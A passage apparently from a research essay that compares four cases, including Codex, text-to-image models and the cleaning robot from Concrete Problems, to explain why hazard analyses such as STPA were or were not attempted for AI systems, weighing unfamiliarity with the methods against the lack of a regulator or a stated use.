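| Text-to-image models | Broad, narrowed to one user | No | Yes, with limited experience | No | Yes, in part |
| The robot in *Concrete Problems* | Yes | No | No sign of any | Not needed, since it is imaginary | No |

The Codex and text-to-image cases show that analysts can start a hazard analysis without a narrow product or a legal requirement, and the text-to-image case shows that they can do so without inside access. The cleaning robot case shows that a narrow use is not enough to prompt an analysis. Whether the people involved knew the methods is the only condition that matches the last column in all four rows. This favors the explanation based on separate fields, at least for who attempted a hazard analysis.

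Four cases cannot settle the matter, particularly since people tend to publish the analyses they did and not the ones they decided against. People may also learn a method because they already think it will be useful, so knowing STPA could partly reflect an existing belief in it. Interviews with the people who wrote the early agendas would help show whether they left out hazard analysis because they had never heard of it or for some other reason.

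The effect of lacking a regulator is harder to separate from the effect of lacking a stated use, because governments mostly regulate products that have a stated use. Both may also affect whether companies routinely analyze the hazards of every product more than whether someone tries such an analysis once. It could help to compare two countries where the triage model's vendor sold the same software, if only one of them required a hazard analysis. The model would have the same stated use in both, so if the vendor analyzed the hazards only where the law required it, the lack of a regulator would be the better explanation.
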